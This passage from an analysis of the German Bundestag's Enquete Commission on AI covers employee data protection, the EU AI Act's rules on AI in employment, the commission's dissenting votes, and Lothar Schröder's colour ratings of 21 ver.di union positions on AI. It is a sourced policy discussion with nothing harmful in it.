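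The project group left the future of social insurance as a whole to another body because it lacked time and considered most of the problems unrelated to AI. It had in mind an expert commission in the next parliamentary term, with members including unions, employers, freelancers, welfare organisations and researchers. This also postponed the dispute about the levy, because how contributions are calculated would be one of that commission's main subjects.

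### Employee data and the EU's AI Act

ver.di's demand for a special law on employee data was much older than the debate about AI. Data protection authorities and unions had called for precise statutory rules since 1984. In 2020 employers mainly had to observe the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allowed them to process data that they needed for the employment relationship. Consent rarely helps, because an employee who depends on the employer can seldom refuse freely.

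The works council's rights do not replace these rules. Data protection law determines whether an employer may evaluate, say, the speed of each warehouse worker. The employer and the works council can negotiate the details only if the law allows the evaluation. The difficulty is deciding what an employer needs. A warehouse manager may think a record of every scan is necessary, while employees may think daily totals are enough. A special law could settle common cases like this before they reach a court.

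The project group on work did not go as far as demanding a law on employee data protection. It said that the old demand for one could become more important because of AI, then recommended good examples, technical standards for anonymising data, clearer guidance on profiling and support for the labour ministry's planned index of employee data protection. The project group on health wrote more directly that Germany needed up-to-date data protection for employees, partly because of AI in nursing. The commission as a whole therefore recognised the need but did not specify what a law should contain.

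The labour ministry set up an advisory board in the summer of 2020, and the board reported in January 2022. The labour and interior ministries then proposed rules in twelve areas and discussed them with unions, employers and others in spring 2023. In March 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case about video lessons by teachers in Hesse, that national provisions on employee data must do more than repeat the GDPR's general conditions. The ruling cast doubt on section 26, whose wording closely resembled the Hessian provision, and added to the pressure for new rules. The labour ministry drafted an employee data act, but the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 before the cabinet had adopted it. When the new government described these steps to the Bundestag in August 2025, Germany still had no such act.

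Meanwhile the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI in employment directly. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit or select staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. Suppliers must meet requirements on data quality and human oversight, and employers must inform affected employees and their representatives before using such a system. These rules resemble several of the commission's recommendations, although its members had disagreed about sorting AI systems into levels of risk. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

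Most of the AI Act's employment rules do not apply yet. In June 2026 a Bundestag committee reported on a motion by the Greens to speed up the Act's implementation in Germany (Deutscher Bundestag, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen*, 2026). Seven weeks later an EU amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems in employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Until then, an employer that uses AI to rank applicants has to comply with data protection law, anti-discrimination law and the works council's rights, but not with the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

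## The dissenting votes and Schröder's own assessment

Not every member supported the joint recommendations. Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting votes and six replies to them in the final report, about one vote for every eleven pages. The number is a poor measure of how divided the commission was, because a dissenting vote could merely add to a joint passage, and a parliamentary group could support the report as a whole while attaching votes to parts of it.

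On 5 November 2020 the Bundestag set aside an hour to debate the report (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung*, 2020). Peter Felser told the chamber that the AfD had approved the report and added several dissenting votes of its own. He considered the joint text the lowest common denominator of all the groups and a first step on a long road.

### What the parties objected to

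Printed paper 19/23700 names the signatories of each dissenting vote. Schröder and Röspel's introduction to their reading edition gives only the totals and mentions no vote or reply by Schröder, so none of these 77 texts can be attributed to him on that basis. Schröder also could not explain his position in the Bundestag debate, because outside experts have no right to speak there.

One disagreement was over data. Nadine Schön said the CDU/CSU wanted to move from collecting no more data than necessary (*Datensparsamkeit*) to handling data carefully (*Datensorgfalt*). She wanted shared data pools managed by trustees, and said her group had argued for such a policy in its dissenting vote. In the more cautious joint text, the commission recommended keeping the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and clearing up legal doubts partly through codes of conduct and certification.

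Schön was speaking about data policy in general, but the difference matters at work. Under data minimisation, a parcel company that wants to predict accidents in its warehouses might keep only the reports of accidents and near misses. With a data pool, it could combine every scanner movement from several companies and probably build a better model, but the same data would show how fast each person works. Schön also wanted to protect personality rights, and a trustee could remove the names before anyone analysed the data. A union could reply that it is safest not to record the movements at all. German legislators have limited power to settle this, since data minimisation is a principle of the GDPR and national law cannot override it.

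Schön also argued against regulation that divides AI systems into very narrow risk classes. The project group on work had been more open to grading systems by risk. In its summary, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the group suggested adapting a model from the Data Ethics Commission, an earlier federal advisory body, which had sorted algorithmic systems into levels by how much harm they could do. Employers and works councils could use such levels to decide which systems needed close attention. The group also wanted a method for assessing how a system benefits different people in a company, so that discussion would not focus only on risks. Grading could save time on harmless software, though employers and works councils might then disagree about the level of a given system, such as shift-planning software.

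Felser named four priorities the AfD had brought to the commission: digital sovereignty, freedom of expression, education, and the protection of medium-sized German companies from international technology groups. He did not mention works councils or link the AfD's votes to particular chapters. Digital sovereignty overlaps with the Amazon works council's problem with software designed in the United States. The commission had proposed better co-determination across borders, whereas Felser wanted Europe to have its own competitive hardware, software and networks. European ownership would not give works councils any new rights, but it might bring the software's designers under European labour law.

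Members could also dissent because a joint text did not go far enough. *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019) includes an objection from an unnamed minority in the economic group that wanted stricter conditions for state support than the majority did. Die Linke and the Greens had both taken the employees' side on co-determination before the report appeared, so a dissenting vote from either group would probably have had quite different reasons from one by an employer-friendly member. Schröder's joint chapter with the FDP's expert, Andrea Martin of IBM, shows that the nominating party does not determine an expert's views.

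### A selection for trade unionists

INPUT Consulting, a non-profit company in Stuttgart that had long worked with Schröder, published the reading edition in November 2020. Schröder and Röspel listed eight criteria for choosing passages. They looked for relevance to working life, support for positions the unions had already adopted, usefulness for initiatives in companies, and help in understanding AI. They also wanted to give an overview of a very long report, help unions discuss how to implement the results, and supply quotable text for influencing the legislature and other rule-making bodies. The eighth criterion was Schröder's personal preferences.

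By these criteria, the edition is a tool for advocacy and cannot replace the full report. To learn what the commission thought on balance, a reader would have to look up what the compilers left out. They made this fairly easy by reprinting the passages unchanged and giving the page in the printed paper for each. Anyone who quotes a passage in a negotiation can look up its context, and should also check whether a member dissented from it.

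Some of the selected passages do not favour the unions. In one, the commission recommends that politicians should not place AI systems under general suspicion and should limit requirements to high-risk applications. In another, it recommends clarifying the GDPR partly through self-regulation. Both passages are useful for checking Schröder's own conclusions, which come near the beginning of the edition.

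### Twenty-one positions in green, yellow and red

ver.di had drawn up a list of requirements for AI. Schröder rated how far, in his own view, the commission had taken up 21 union positions. Green stood for agreement, yellow for partial agreement and red for none. Although Röspel helped to compile the edition, the ratings are Schröder's.

| Union position | Schröder's rating |
|---|---|
| Ethical, democratic and social standards for AI | Green |
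| A ban on autonomous weapons | Green |
| AI that is transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times | Green |
| More jobs created than lost through AI | Green |
| A fair distribution of work | Yellow |
| A share for everyone in the gains from AI, for example through training and preventive health care | Green |
| Stronger statutory social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Yellow |
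| A legal right to lifelong further training | Yellow |
| State-funded part-time training leave | Red |
| AI that makes work easier and better | Green |
| A binding check for dangers before any use of AI | Green |
| No use of AI to disguise human responsibility | Green |
| No orders from machines to people | Green |
| Technology that suits people, instead of people who have to behave like machines | Green |
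| A special data protection law for employees | Yellow |
| The earliest possible involvement of employees and their representatives | Green |
| Support and advice for works councils | Green |
| Binding exclusion of dangers from AI from the outset | Green |
| Clear labelling of chatbots | Green |
| Encouragement and protection for whistleblowers | Red |
| More knowledge about AI, with funding for research on safety and work | Green |

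That makes 15 green ratings, four yellow and two red. If a yellow counts as half, the commission adopted 17 of 21 positions, or 81%. The percentage means little, because it gives the labelling of chatbots the same weight as a legal right to training. The table contains no reasons or page numbers, so readers have to compare each rating with the report themselves.

Several green ratings are well supported. The project group wanted employees and their representatives to help define a system's goals, which would involve them about as early as possible. It also called for research on jobs, working conditions and how people and machines interact. The commission wrote that machines do not become more responsible as they become more capable, because only a human can bear responsibility.

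The commission gave a legal reason for caution about AI in public administration, where many ver.di members work. When the law gives an official discretion, a court must be able to examine the main reasons for the decision. It concluded that an authority could use AI for such decisions only if the system revealed those reasons, which neural networks and other learning systems did not yet do. Full automation was possible only where a statute expressly allowed it and prescribed a fixed result for given facts.

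The green rating for transparent and controllable AI is less convincing outside this field. The union's demand applies to all AI at all times. The commission acknowledged that AI systems' behaviour is often hard to understand, and wanted transparency requirements to depend on how critical a system was in its particular use. A company could therefore use an opaque system for a harmless purpose and still meet the commission's recommendations, but not the union's demand.

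The two positions on dangers also differ more than their ratings do. Employers already had to carry out a risk assessment, so there was a legal basis for checking AI before it was used at work. Excluding every danger from the outset is a much stricter standard. The commission's proposals of certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments were too weak to meet it, especially since the commission wanted to confine requirements to high-risk applications.

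Schröder gave the commission a green rating on jobs, for an outcome that no commission can guarantee. Its vision for 2030 included more jobs being created than lost, but members had admitted how little evidence they had. They shared the union's hope without predicting that it would come true.

Members may all have opposed autonomous weapons in principle, but they disagreed about whether to negotiate for a ban, and a ban that would bind other countries is hard to imagine without negotiations. Yellow would have reflected this disagreement better.

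Whether machines may give people orders depends on what counts as an order. The project group expected AI systems to take some control over a situation, for example by starting an action or coordinating people. A warehouse system that tells a worker which shelf to go to next already does this. Under the group's approach, the company would have to analyse the system's role and preserve a high degree of autonomy for employees. The instruction is closer to advice if the worker can choose another route, but the worker will probably experience it as an order if the software reports every deviation to a supervisor.

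Changing these five ratings (transparency, the exclusion of dangers, jobs, weapons and orders from machines) to yellow would leave ten green, nine yellow and two red. Schröder could defend the original ratings by saying he was judging whether the commission shared the union's aims. By that standard, though, his red for whistleblowing looks harsh, because the final report lists whistleblowing among employees' tasks. Red makes more sense if the test is whether employees get what the union demanded. Someone who reports a biased recruitment system needs protection from dismissal, and listing whistleblowing as a task does not provide it. Germany introduced general protection for whistleblowers in 2023 to comply with an EU directive.

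The other red rating concerned state-funded part-time training leave, which employees could also have used directly. Under such a scheme, a person works fewer hours to study, and the state makes up part of the lost pay. Someone who earns €3,000 a month before tax and halves their hours loses €1,500, which many people could not afford even if the course were free. The commission's call for massive investment in training did not solve the problem of lost pay.

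Five of the six positions without a green rating asked for a particular law, payment or protection. The sixth, the fair distribution of work, was more general. The project group had been reluctant to propose detailed legislation because it thought AI was developing too fast and had too many uses for parliament to foresee every requirement. It wanted parliament to set the essential conditions and enable others to make more specific rules. This approach helps works councils, which can negotiate over individual systems, but it does less for a courier without a works council or an insurance clerk who wants to retrain for another industry.

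The table also leaves out some of what the union side gained in the text. Its two positions on employees' representatives are for early involvement and for support and advice. Neither covers the right of initiative on training or the influence on workload, both of which the project group recommended. The table therefore overstates ver.di's success on broad principles and largely omits its success in getting recommendations on co-determination.

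### Praise from different sides

Felser's description of the report as the lowest common denominator is compatible with Schröder's 15 green ratings, because hardly anyone in the commission would have argued that AI should make work worse or hide human responsibility. Agreement on these points was still useful to ver.di, which could quote a text that several parties and business representatives had supported, but it did not establish what employers would have to do.

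The SPD was more specific about its achievements. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's statement of 28 October 2020, Röspel listed more research on the labour market and on how people and machines interact in companies, a public and political discussion about the future of social security, and an expansion of co-determination. Only the expansion of co-determination would directly change the balance of rights between employers and employees. Röspel and Schröder had both worked on the text, so the party was partly praising its own work.

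Daniela Kolbe, the SPD politician who chaired the commission, chose a similar emphasis in the Bundestag. She told members concerned with the labour market that people worried most about their own jobs, and pointed them to the proposals for research and better co-determination. She wanted parliament to implement the report quickly. Schön, speaking for the CDU/CSU, began by citing a study in which two out of three respondents wanted to use the opportunities of AI, compared with about half who had been optimistic two years earlier. She thought parliament's discussion of the technology had contributed to this, though she did not credit the commission alone.

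Another CDU member, Andreas Steier, had sat in the project group on work with Schröder. Commenting on the commission's first results, he wanted AI to serve people and called for a balance between opportunity and security. His statement predates the final recommendations, so it is not a judgment on them, but it does show how much the general language of the CDU and the unions had in common.

The president of Bitkom (2020) called the final report a mammoth work with a unique overview of AI and possible political measures. This praise did not necessarily extend to every measure, and Bitkom's later demand for faster co-determination procedures differed sharply from what ver.di wanted. Bavaria's digital minister, Judith Gerlach, also welcomed the results. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Gerlach zu Enquete-Kommission „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2020), she asked for clear rules and openness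 to the technology, and saw enormous opportunities in fields from autonomous driving to medical diagnosis.

In the press article *Nicht besonders clever*, Hoffmann (2020) found that the commission had no convincing answers to the questions AI raises for journalism, such as the use of programs that write articles and of algorithms that influence what readers see. This criticism concerned the media chapter, and Schröder was not in the project group for that chapter.

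The SPD parliamentary group said that the Works Council Modernisation Act took up the commission's first recommendations, citing easier access to experts on AI. The law does match those recommendations, although the government's plans predated the commission's report. Schröder continued to write for works councils. He later wrote about generative AI at work with Matthias Spielkamp and Karl-Heinz Brandl, including practical advice on ChatGPT, which did not exist when the commission finished, and questions that works councils should ask about such systems.
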